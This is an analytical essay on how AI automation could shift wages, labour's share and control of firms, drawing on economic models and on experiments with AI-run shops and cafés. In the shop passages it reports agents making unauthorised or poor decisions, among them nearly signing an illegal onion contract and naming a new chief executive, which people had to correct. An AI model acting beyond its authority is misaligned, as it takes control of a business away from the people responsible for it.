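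This calculation assumes that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second. Restrepo's range goes up to 10^18, which would add about eight years. The calculation also assumes that brain-like software for every kind of work already exists.

#### Would workers be better off?

Restrepo proves that total wages in this economy never fall below what they were before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could leave, set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. But the proof compares the new economy with one that had no computing power. In the toy model, the wage also never falls below 1, the wage with no machines, yet workers who were earning 2.05 still lose half their pay.

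Workers would not gain by setting up a separate zone. To produce as they did at 40% automation, they would need machines, and each machine would now rent for 1 instead of 0.34. After paying the rent, they would earn exactly 1. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, and workers who leave a modern factory would need many such resources. The result rules out pay below the level of an economy without machines, but that level is lower than present-day wages.

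The path to this outcome depends on what is scarce. If general AI exists but computing power is limited, machines take over tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful but better algorithms are lacking, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some workers' pay. People whose skills machines cannot yet copy earn a large premium until the last of their tasks becomes automatable. A shortage of AI chips would therefore give workers time to adjust, but it would also slow growth.

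#### Tasks that machines could do at a price

Wages depend heavily on whether a task is impossible for machines or just expensive to automate. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise forever if the tail of tasks that machines cannot do is thick enough. If those tasks are only expensive to automate, rising wages eventually make automating them worthwhile.

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, reach a similar result through a different mechanism. In their model, doing a task produces data that makes machines better at it, so workers gradually train their own replacements. When tasks are complements, machines slowly take over almost all of them, but people keep a long tail of tasks that they still do more cheaply than machines. Wages rise at first and then stagnate, even if capital grows explosively. A large number of remaining human jobs is therefore weak evidence that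 wages will keep rising.

The limit on wages disappears if customers value having a human do the work. Restrepo argues that enough computing could make up for a missing human touch, and imagines a tireless AI therapist who knows the patient perfectly. That is plausible for therapy, where patients mainly want to get better, but less so for sport, where a faster machine would not improve a race between people. Trammell and Korinek note that real spending on horses and sailboats has not fallen towards zero since engines replaced them. If people spent a constant fraction of their growing incomes on human services, labour's share of income would stay above zero and wages would grow with the economy.

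### What the models assume

These results depend on competition. If firms in the toy model have enough market power to keep 20% of output as extra profit, the wage at 40% automation drops from 2.05 to 1.64 with no change in technology. *Resolving the automation paradox* includes the same caveat about its own result. If market power is causing the labour share to fall, wages should fall too, not rise.

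They also mostly assume a fixed list of tasks. Daron Acemoglu and Restrepo had earlier emphasised that technology creates new work as well as replacing old work. In the toy model, if new human tasks reduced the automated share of tasks from 60% to 50%, labour's share of income would rise from 40% to 50% and the wage from 1.80 to 2.00.

Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs combine old abilities. A person who writes prompts for an AI system still has to decide on a goal, write, read and judge the result. Trammell and Korinek accept that new work has made full automation more distant than a list of today's tasks suggests. But once machines have all the underlying human abilities, they can do the new tasks as well. New tasks are therefore a good reason to expect wages to hold up during narrow automation, but not after general AI.

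Saving matters just as much, because it pays for the machines. The 18% growth in Korinek and Suh's calculations requires people to save 56% of output. If people saved 20%, about what they reinvest today, new capital would only replace what wore out. Almost any steady rate of automation would then eventually outpace investment. Korinek and Suh's model assumes that people save more because returns are higher, but Trammell and Korinek note that higher interest rates can raise or lower saving.

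Automation also changes who saves. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save less than those who live mainly on capital, so shifting income from workers to capital owners could speed up investment. They also cite economists who stress that retired people own much of the capital and spend it.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) examines when automation can pay for itself without workers' savings. Suppose workers save 10% of their income, owners save 30%, and continued automation costs 0.6 a year. At 40% automation in the toy model, owners save 0.41 and workers save 0.20, which together just cover the cost. At 60%, owners save 0.81 and can cover it alone. Until owners can do so, cutting wages too quickly can leave automation without enough funding. After that, falling wages no longer restrain investment,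 at least on the financing side.

Edhan and Hellman also show why average pay can be misleading. If half of all jobs disappear and pay in the others rises by 20%, workers' total income falls by 40%, even though average pay rises among people who are still employed.

### Who receives the capital income

In Korinek and Suh's basic model, a representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, this household gets richer because its capital income rises by more than its wages fall. Whether workers as a group lose income to owners therefore depends on how much capital the workers own, which the model leaves out.

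In the toy model, going from 40% to full automation lowers a worker's wage by 1.05 and raises the earnings of each machine by 0.66. A worker therefore needs to own 1.6 machines to break even, which is 40% of an equal share, since there are four machines per worker. The total income of someone who owns an equal share rises from 3.41 to 5.00, while the income of someone who owns nothing falls from 2.05 to 1.00. Wage forecasts therefore support premise 3 only when combined with evidence that most workers own far less than an equal share.

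Owners of capital don't all gain equally. When AI suddenly becomes able to do many tasks, the economy has too little of the specific equipment those tasks require. In Korinek and Suh's example, computing power earns very high returns at first, while ordinary capital earns less. As companies build more computing power, its returns fall to the market rate, so early owners of scarce chips could earn much higher returns, but only until the shortage ends.

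None of these models includes a manager, a board or a shareholder vote. Firms automatically choose the cheapest way to do each task, so if owners receive 60% of income, that share doesn't depend on who makes the firm's decisions. The models can therefore be used to test whether owners get richer, but they provide no evidence for premise 2, that the people who run or own firms decide what the machines do.

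### The American labour share in 2026

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), labour's share of output in American nonfarm businesses was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The bureau first estimated 53.0% for that quarter, so changes of a few tenths of a point mean little.

A broader measure is lower still. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports Commerce Department figures for pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income. On those figures, 2026 is on track to be the first year since 1929 with a share below half. The two percentages differ because they cover different parts of the economy, so the gap between them is not evidence of a trend.

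The task model predicts that the labour share will fall as automation advances, but a falling share is weak evidence that AI is the cause. The decline between 1987 and 2019 came before chatbots could do office work. *Resolving the automation paradox* lists several other leading explanations for it, including globalisation, weaker unions, an ageing population and the growth of dominant firms.

Economists cannot tell from labour's share alone which of these explanations is right. In the toy model, the share would be about 53% if machines did 47% of the tasks and markets were competitive. It would be almost the same if machines did 40% and firms kept 12% of output as monopoly profit. To show that AI was responsible, economists would need to find that labour's share had fallen more in industries that used AI heavily than in similar industries that didn't, and that the difference began after the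 heavy users adopted it.

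## How to model an economy where one kind of work is automated first

The models in the previous section don't distinguish between cognitive and physical tasks. To compare the two orders of automation, we have to model output *Y* as a function of cognitive work *C* and physical work *P*, and see who gains when machines make one plentiful while the other stays scarce.

### When one kind of work becomes plentiful

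Economists often combine two inputs with a formula in which the elasticity of substitution is constant. With equal weights it is

*Y* = (½*C*^ρ + ½*P*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ = 1 − 1/σ and σ is the elasticity. In a competitive market, physical work earns the fraction *P*^ρ/(*C*^ρ + *P*^ρ) of all income.

Suppose the economy starts with one unit of each, so that output is 1 and each kind of work earns 0.50. AI then raises *C* to 9 while *P* stays at 1:

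| Elasticity | Output | Share of income earned by *P* | Income of *P* | Income of each unit of *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 90% | 1.62 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 50% | 1.50 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 25% | 1.00 | 0.33 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, cognitive and physical work are complements. The same number of builders can do little with nine times as many blueprints, so blueprints become almost worthless and builders earn most of the income. At an elasticity of 2, cognitive work can often replace physical work, as a video call can replace a flight, and most of the income goes to whoever supplies the cognitive work.

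Income from physical work rises in every row, because more cognitive work always makes physical work more productive. The elasticity determines whether that income grows faster or slower than the economy.

The elasticity also affects how much AI its owners want to supply. Suppose people provide one unit of cognitive work and a single firm owns all the AI. At an elasticity of 0.5, the firm earns 0.16 if it supplies eight units and 0.25 if it supplies two. A monopolist would therefore limit the supply of AI, while competing firms would keep adding it and drive down the price.

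### Who supplies the scarce work

In the first row, 90% of income is paid for physical work, but that money is divided among everyone who helps supply that work. Building a house takes a site and a crane as well as builders, so the owners of the site and the crane are paid too.

Suppose physical work, *P*, depends equally on labour and on a fixed stock of land and machines, so that *P* = √(labour × land and machines). At first, one person does cognitive work and another does physical work. AI then takes over all the cognitive work and raises the amount done to 9, and the person who used to do it takes a physical job.

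| Income | Before | After, elasticity 0.5 | After, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original physical worker | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| The former office worker | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Owners of land and machines | 0.25 | 1.06 | 0.62 |
| Owners of AI | 0 | 0.33 | 3.14 |
| Labour's share | 75% | 43% | 14% |

The former office worker gains 6% in one case and loses 38% in the other. The owners of land and machines gain a lot in both cases because cognitive work is cheap and they have twice as many people to hire. When the two kinds of work are complements, the owners of land and machines earn three times as much as the owners of AI. If cognitive work is automated first, the biggest winners could therefore be the owners of mines and building land rather than the owners of AI companies.

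### Office workers who take physical jobs

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, build a fuller version of this economy, in which workers move between the two kinds of work until both pay the same. People and physical capital produce physical work, which includes any job that has to happen in person, even surgery and classroom teaching. People and AI produce what Kording and Marinescu call intelligence. Physical work and intelligence then combine into final output. Economists call this a nested model because each input to the final formula has its own formula.

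In Kording and Marinescu's model, AI can easily replace people in intelligence work, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.2. Intelligence and physical work replace each other less easily, with an elasticity of only 0.6. Nobody has measured this second elasticity directly, so Kording and Marinescu use an estimate for capital and labour in American manufacturing.

They then raise the fraction of intelligence tasks that AI can do, while holding the amounts of AI and physical capital fixed. Solving their equations with the baseline values gives:

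| Intelligence tasks automated | Workers in physical jobs | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 0.75 | 0.65 | 86% |
| 25% | 57% | 2.80 | 0.86 | 31% |
| 50% | 71% | 3.50 | 0.85 | 24% |
| 90% | 93% | 4.22 | 0.75 | 18% |
| 100% | 100% | 4.36 | 0.70 | 16% |

Wages rise and then fall for much the same reasons as in the task model, except that displaced workers crowd into physical jobs, where they share the same machines. The wage peaks at about 30% automation and then drops by almost a fifth, but ends slightly higher than it began. Labour's share falls throughout, most steeply while wages are still rising.

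The model allows wages to rise and then fall, but the data do not establish that they will. Kording and Marinescu say they chose two of the weights to illustrate this path. If physical work counts for 35% in the final formula instead of 20%, wages rise all the way to full automation.

The baseline also fits the present workforce badly. Kording and Marinescu suggest that computers had already automated around 14% of intelligence tasks by 2018. At that level, their equations put 48% of workers in physical jobs, compared with the 30% they take from American data. The equations also put the wage within about 2% of its peak, but this does not show that American wages are about to fall.

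Workers do much better if the amount of AI grows during automation. Kording and Marinescu simulate AI taking over all intelligence tasks within five years. If the amount of AI doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off. If it doubles every two years, wages rise more slowly but still don't fall. With this slower growth and an elasticity of 1.33 between physical work and intelligence, wages do fall for a while, but they recover after full automation and can keep growing without limit.

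Wages level off in the fast case because physical work becomes the bottleneck, which Kording and Marinescu call "intelligence saturation". With unlimited AI, their baseline equations still give a wage of 4.8, about seven times the starting level. Labour receives 35% of income, the owners of physical capital 65%, and the owners of AI almost nothing. With the original fixed amount of AI, its owners would have received 54%.

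More physical capital also helps workers. Doubling it raises the wage at full automation from 0.70 to 0.94. Kording and Marinescu therefore recommend investing in physical capital while slowing automation. They also suggest taxing virtual substitutes for physical goods and in-person services, which would protect wages but lower output.

In Kording and Marinescu's model, wages can fall only if automation pushes a growing share of workers into physical jobs, and statisticians can check whether that is happening. The evidence they cite from before late 2025 suggested the opposite. Firms that didn't use AI were growing less than firms that did, which reduced the share of jobs in occupations such as preparing and serving food.

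The ceiling on output is less convincing as a forecast for the whole economy, because it assumes that physical capital is fixed. If AI helped firms build robots faster, as Binder and Forethought expect, physical capital would grow and the ceiling would rise. Kording and Marinescu also support saturation with studies of the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which saved the average American worker 1.4% of working time. Those studies are weak evidence about AI that can do whole jobs.

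### An eighty-year wait for robots

Marc Bara's *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* lets machines take over physical work too, but much later. Bara adapts Restrepo's model, in which wages depend on the cost of computing, and sets the elasticity at 1, so that *Y* = √(*C* × *P*). The amount of each kind of work is the human hours spent on it plus the hours that computers can replace:

hours of work = human hours + operations/operations needed per hour

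An hour of cognitive work takes 10^14 operations and an hour of physical work takes 10^21. People work a billion hours a year in total. Computers can initially perform 10^22 operations a year, and this capacity grows continuously at a rate of 0.2 a year.

Computers can match a billion hours of cognitive work once they reach 10^23 operations a year, which takes ln(10)/0.2, or 11.5 years. Matching a billion hours of physical work requires 10^30 operations a year, which takes ln(10^8)/0.2, or 92 years.

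Bara's table lists labour's share of income as 1.0 at the start, 0.5 after 11.5 years and 0.0 after 100. Only the middle value follows from the equations:

- At the start, computers already replace 10^8 hours of cognitive work, a tenth of what people do. Labour's share is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91.
- After 100 years, computers have 4.85 times the capacity needed to match all human hours in physical work. Labour's share is 1/(1 + 4.85), or about 0.17.

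Rounding a sixth of national income down to zero is a large error, and it probably comes from treating the two dates as the same kind of event. The first, at 11.5 years, is when the last people leave cognitive work. The second, at 92 years, is when computers begin to do physical work, because until then each additional computer is more useful on cognitive tasks. Labour still receives half of all income then. Its share falls to 5% around year 107 and to 1% around year 115.

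The wage grows by 10% a year between the two dates, about 3,000-fold in total. It then stops growing, because employers can buy computing instead.

The example's dates are unreliable, even apart from the very large amount of computing it assumes for physical work. Bara's introduction puts the world's AI capacity at 10^22 FLOPS, a unit that normally means operations per second, while the example uses 10^22 per year. The per-second figure is about 32 million times larger. With that figure and the same computing requirements, computers could have done all the world's cognitive work before the example begins, which is false. The example is useful for showing how labour's share changes during a long gap, but not for predicting how long the gap will be.

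Bara also considers a physical task that no machine can do, and concludes that labour would keep half of all income permanently. This holds only if the elasticity is exactly 1. As cognitive work became unlimited, labour's share would rise towards 100% at an elasticity of 0.5 and fall towards zero at 2. The result also assumes that people do the physical work without land or machines, whose owners would otherwise take part of the income.

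### Reversing the order

Swapping *C* and *P* leaves the formula unchanged. Suppose robots raised physical work to 9 while cognitive work stayed at 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, cognitive work would earn 90% of income. If people did all the cognitive work with little equipment, labour's share could be higher than it is today, even though manual workers had lost their livelihoods.

We therefore cannot tell from labour's share of income which kind of work machines took over first. Like the task models, the formula leaves out who controls capital. The order of automation changes whose skills are scarce, so electricians and nurses gain if cognitive work is automated first, while engineers, researchers and executives gain if physical work is.

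Displaced workers may also find it easier to switch to the other kind of work if cognitive work is automated first. AI could coach a former accountant through simple building work, although skilled trades would still take longer to learn. If physical work is automated first, a welder replaced by a robot would have no such AI to help with engineering. If manual workers couldn't switch at all, a unit of their work would earn 0.02 at an elasticity of 0.5, compared with 1.62 for a unit of cognitive work.

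This gives some support to the claim that physical-first automation would make executives richer. But their gain would come from being paid for scarce work, and it would disappear once AI could do that work. Executives who wanted to keep the gain would have to save enough of their pay to become owners of capital.

### Robots and people who do not save

In *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018) study how ownership and scarce skills can reinforce each other. They separate robots, which compete with workers, from traditional capital such as buildings, which makes workers more productive. In their model, capitalists save and invest, while workers spend everything they earn.

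In the simplest version of Berg and colleagues' model, robots can do any job. Better robots reduce wages at first if the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers exceeds σ₁/θ. Here σ₁ is the elasticity of substitution between traditional capital and labour, whether human or robot, and θ is traditional capital's share of costs. Berg and colleagues set σ₁ to 0.5 and θ to 0.35, which gives a threshold of about 1.4. They assume an elasticity between robots and workers of at least 2.5, so wages fall at first.

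Wages later recover because robots need buildings and other equipment too. High returns lead capitalists to invest in this traditional capital, which eventually raises demand for workers. In one simulation, robots become three times as productive, with most of the gain coming within 15 years. Investors at first put so much money into robots that traditional capital shrinks by 4% in five years. Wages take about 20 years to return to their starting level. In the long run, output is 71% higher and wages are 24% higher, but labour's share falls from 61% to 44%.

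If robots are perfect substitutes for people, wages never recover. In the simulation, they end up 13.4% lower, while the economy and capitalists' income keep growing. Adding tasks that only people can do helps less than one might expect. With the standard values, wages still stay low for 27 years.

In the version closest to a physical-first order, robots replace only low-skill workers. The match is imperfect because "robots" in the paper include computers and AI, and because some physical work, such as an electrician's, is highly skilled, while some office work takes little training. In this version, skilled workers' pay rises by 56% to 157% in the long run, while low-skill pay falls by 26% to 56%. Low-skill workers' share of national income drops from 31% to between 8% and 18%.

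These figures fit the claim that workers would lose income to owners, but they result partly from the model's assumptions. In this version, skilled workers are also the capitalists, so the people with scarce skills own the robots. Low-skill workers never save, so they can never buy any. Even so, Berg and colleagues calculate that in the simulation with a 20-year recovery, government transfers peaking at 2.7% of GDP would protect these workers' income and still leave capitalists better off.

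### What industrial robots did to wages and jobs

Factory robots provide evidence about machines that take over physical work while people still do the thinking. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) compares American commuting zones, areas within which people live and work. It estimates each area's exposure to robots from advances in robotics in each industry and the industries that employed people there. Simply comparing areas with many and few robots would be misleading, because a company might buy robots in response to local conditions such as a labour shortage.

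One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The areas most exposed to robots after 1990 had not followed a different trend before then, which makes it less likely that they were declining anyway. In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo also separated the effect of robots from the effects of offshoring and imports from China and Mexico.

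Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace?* states the same result as 3.3 jobs lost nationally for each robot added in manufacturing between 1990 and 2007. The figures agree because a thousand workers correspond to a population of roughly 1,650, and 0.2% of 1,650 is 3.3. MIT Sloan puts the total loss at about 400,000 jobs, or only about 0.25% of the American workforce.

The direction of these effects supports premise 3 for the workers who competed with robots, but their size is a poor guide to a future with many more robots. The earlier estimate that half of America's physical work would take 37 million robots implies about 230 robots for every thousand workers. Multiplying the study's results by 230 gives a 97% fall in wages and a fall of 46 percentage points in the employment rate. An estimate based on small differences between areas cannot predict the effects of such a large change,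 because prices, investment and people's choice of jobs would change too.

### Scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic's research institute, contains the most detailed recent model of an economy where cognitive work is automated first. It divides American workers into those in cognitive occupations, who make up 62.4% of the total, and everyone else. In the model, AI affects only the cognitive group. Displaced workers have to search for new jobs, which are harder to find outside their old group.

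AI did about 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026, by the model's estimate. The three scenarios differ in how much this share rises by 2030, how much AI improves productivity, how often it replaces people instead of helping them, and how hard it is for workers to change occupations.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
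| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Income from capital, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Labour's share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

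Owners collect nearly all the growth in the extreme scenario. Workers as a whole earn about what they would have earned without AI, since 45.2% of an economy 32.4% larger is about 60% of the original. Among workers, total pay in cognitive occupations falls by 31%, and other occupations gain almost as much money as these lose. Compensating the cognitive workers would take transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare.

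Whether average wages rise depends on how readily investors supply more capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the stock of capital grows by 3% for each 1% rise in its return. Under that assumption, average wages in the extreme scenario are 9.7% higher than without AI. If the stock grew by only 1% for each 1% rise, wages would be 9.2% lower than without AI. If investors supplied any amount of capital at an unchanged return, wages would be 30.1% higher. A shortage of data centres and power plants would therefore benefit their existing owners at workers' expense.

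Statistics on pay alone could miss most of the damage to cognitive workers, who can lose through unemployment as well as lower pay. In the extreme scenario, if pay adjusted immediately, it would fall by 42.2% and only 2.6% of these workers would be unemployed. If pay hardly adjusted, it would end up 2.8% higher than without AI, but 24% of them would be unemployed.

Korinek and colleagues do not present the scenarios as forecasts or assign probabilities to them. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model ignores whether anyone can afford to buy the extra output. Falling demand could push unemployment above the levels in the table, especially in the extreme scenario, though spending by owners and investors might replace part of the spending lost from workers.

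The division between the two groups is also rough. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the interactive version of the model, suggests that displaced programmers might become nurses because nursing is less exposed to AI. But the technical paper counts healthcare practitioners as cognitive workers, and official statistics include registered nurses in that category. Surgeons and teachers are in the cognitive group too, while Kording and Marinescu count surgery and classroom teaching as physical work.

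The scenarios leave out advanced robots, even though higher pay for physical work would encourage firms to buy them. A worker who costs $30 an hour would cost about $40 after a rise of 33.6%. Agility's next warehouse robot would cost roughly the same per hour on a single shift, so firms would already break even if one robot could replace one worker.

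## How to tell who directs a firm when machines do most of its work

Premise 2 of the control argument is that machines still need people to direct them, so the people who run or own firms decide what the machines do. But the people who run a large firm rarely own most of it, and they often want different things than the owners do.

### Owners and executives

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means examined the 200 largest American companies outside banking. Managers controlled 44% of these companies, which held 58% of the group's wealth, because no shareholder owned enough stock to direct the company. The largest shareholder of the telephone company AT&T owned less than 1% of its stock. Berle and Means called this the separation of ownership and control.

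Shareholders face what economists call a principal-agent problem. They are the principals, and they rely on agents, the managers, who know more about the work and may have other aims. Suppose a chief executive is about to waste $10 million on a pointless acquisition. Someone who owns 0.01% of the shares would lose $1,000, so it isn't worth it for them to spend $5,000 exposing the plan, even if doing so would save shareholders as a group $10 million.

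Ownership and control stay together when a founder runs the firm and holds shares with extra votes. If those shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, a founder with 13% of the shares has 60% of the votes.

AI could shift power toward either owners or executives. If an AI system could examine an acquisition for $50, even a small shareholder would find the analysis worth paying for. But the system would need the company's internal records, and executives decide who sees those. Without the records, shareholders would depend on executives who themselves depend on AI, which would put one more agent between the owners and the work.

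### The parts of an executive's job

An executive's job includes at least five kinds of work, and AI would not take them over at the same time.

| Part of the job | Physical-first order | Cognitive-first order |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | People | People, increasingly from options that AI has drafted |
| Allocating money | People, helped by software | AI within limits that people set |
| Supervising | People, who oversee machines and office staff | AI for daily work, with people checking samples |
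| Negotiating | People | AI for routine deals, people where personal trust matters |
| Bearing legal responsibility | People | People |

If physical work is automated first, executives command machines that cannot plan. Premise 2 is then nearly true by definition, because someone still has to do the thinking, though not necessarily an executive. A factory that has replaced 2,000 manual workers with robots may depend on 20 engineers to keep the robots running, and losing one of those engineers would disrupt it much more than losing one manual worker did.

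When cognitive work is automated first, AI can do an executive's planning, budgeting and correspondence, while people who can fix a boiler remain scarce. An executive who adds nothing to the AI's plans still contributes the authority of a signature and a legal identity. Whether the executive controls the firm depends on how they use that authority.

AI agents can already negotiate small deals without a person. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents traded goods for the company's staff through its messaging system, and once trading had begun, they made offers and closed deals without asking anyone for approval. Anthropic ran four versions of the market and used one to decide who got what. Negotiating a merger is very different from selling belongings to colleagues, in part because each side also wants to know who will be answerable if a promise fails.

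### What company law requires

Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires every director to be human. A British company needs at least one human director, and the management board of a German stock corporation can have only human members, so an AI system cannot legally be the board in any of these cases.

A Delaware corporation or a British private company needs only one director. Someone who worked 2,000 hours a year and sat on the boards of 100 such companies would have 20 hours a year for each.

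Directors can also delegate. Delaware law lets a board direct a business without managing it day to day, and protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. Legislators wrote the statute with human advisers in mind, and it is unclear how far courts would extend this protection to advice from AI. British directors must exercise independent judgement, so approving whatever an AI system proposes would be legally risky. But a court would usually examine this only after something had gone wrong.

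Rules for other kinds of company may be looser. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law on limited liability companies could let software run one that has no human members, though other lawyers dispute this. For ordinary corporations, the law ensures that a person is answerable for decisions but does little to ensure that this person made or understood them.

### Shops with an AI manager

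The most direct tests of AI management come from Andon Labs, a start-up that studies AI safety by giving AI agents real businesses to run. The first was a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, run by a version of Claude that staff called Claudius. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claudius at first lost money and let customers talk it into selling tungsten cubes below cost.

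For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what it had paid for its stock. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer. Claudius still could not pay for anything itself, so a person saw every purchase before it went through.

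Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss called Seymour Cash to impose financial discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up an item's full price. When Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, Seymour agreed about eight times as often as it refused. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

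People had to step in when both systems went wrong together. Claudius and Seymour were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. Another time, Claudius announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive, and the project's overseers had to restore Seymour to the post.

Andon Labs gave its later agents more freedom. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff after phone interviews. About five months after the shop first made the news, its $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

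In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna accepted the title of "de facto CEO" and described people at Andon Labs as its board of advisers. The shop's first dismissal suggests that Luna was less independent than this implies. An employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Andon Labs told Luna to look up the policy and reconsider whether the employee was a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal only after that, and people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out. The lab was also the worker's legal employer.

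The clerk at Andon Market also had some control. Slashdot quotes him as saying "It's almost like I'm running the store" and describing the AI, Luna, as having a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because doing so would have left the shop floor unattended.

In Stockholm, an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, got $21,000 to run a café. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity, suppliers and a permit for outdoor seating, but ordered too much bread on some days and failed to order it in time on others. In about its first month, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its budget, some of it on setting up. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that by November the café had fewer than ten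 purchases on most days, and that on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

In each case, people chose the kind of business, its goal and its budget, and the AI made most of the decisions about how to run it. This supports premise 2, but partly because the AI's mistakes were easy to see, which may not last. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes an account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The staff needed no management training to overrule Mona, but a mistake in a five-year investment plan would be much harder to spot.

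The poor results are also weak evidence about the best AI systems of late 2026. Luna was running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it recommended the dismissal, and stronger models were already available. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concluded that the company's agents were clearly not ready to manage businesses alone. By June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted that people could run the office vending machine much better than AI (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). He guessed that AI was about two years from being able to run something like Walmart. But he has a company to promote, and Andon Market's losses suggest that moving from a vending machine to even a small shop is difficult.

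Better evidence may come from ordinary businesses. In September 2026, Andon Labs announced a research preview of Pion, a system that lets others hand a company over to AI agents with access to its email and bank account. The owners of these companies will be less interested in finding failures than Andon Labs is, and may be slower to notice them.

### AI's share of the work at Anthropic

AI companies use AI in their own work more heavily than almost any other firms. Anthropic said that Claude was writing 80% of its code in June 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*) and more than 90% in September (Anthropic securities filing).

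Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude, with people supervising, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In the same month, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*). These figures are compatible because writing code is only part of developing AI. If coding had taken half of researchers' time, and AI did nine-tenths of it instantly, research would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

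Claude is also getting better at deciding what to do next. Anthropic tested whether it could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web reports that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is the part of research that most resembles management, so this result matters more for premise 2 than the share of code does.

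Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions of people using Claude for programming. It found that people did most of the planning: they usually decided what to do, while Claude usually decided how. Users who knew more about the subject got more work out of each instruction. But the study covered interactive sessions, which a person has to start, so it would have missed agents started by other agents, where people probably do less of the planning.

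How much people delegate also depends on the product. A later Anthropic study of usage found that a typical blog post takes 13 rounds of conversation in the company's chat and office products, but only one human instruction in its programming tool. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations.

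There is less evidence about what managers delegate. Managers made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's survey of Claude users, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, so managers seem to use Claude mostly for other things, such as writing and analysis. Many respondents, especially experienced ones, said AI cannot exercise judgement or manage people. They may be right, but people whose jobs consist of judgement have an obvious interest in believing this.

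### Whether approval keeps people in charge

People can direct work they could not do themselves. A hospital board that cannot perform surgery can still set the hospital's priorities, compare survival rates and dismiss a bad surgeon. On this view, executives who set an AI system's goals and can replace it remain in charge however clever it is. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that more and more human jobs will consist of controlling AI, and Petersson's prediction that top executives will keep their jobs, with far fewer people working under them.

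Drexler's model of AI services has another advantage for executives. If no single AI agent has to run the firm, they can ask one system for a plan, a second for objections and a third for a cost estimate.

However, a second opinion is only useful if it is independent. If two reviewers each miss 20% of serious errors, both will miss only 4% if their mistakes are independent, but 20% if they have the same blind spots. Seymour Cash was supposed to correct Claudius's generosity but was just as generous in other ways. Executives who want AI systems to check each other would at least need models from different developers, and even those may have learned the same mistakes from similar data.

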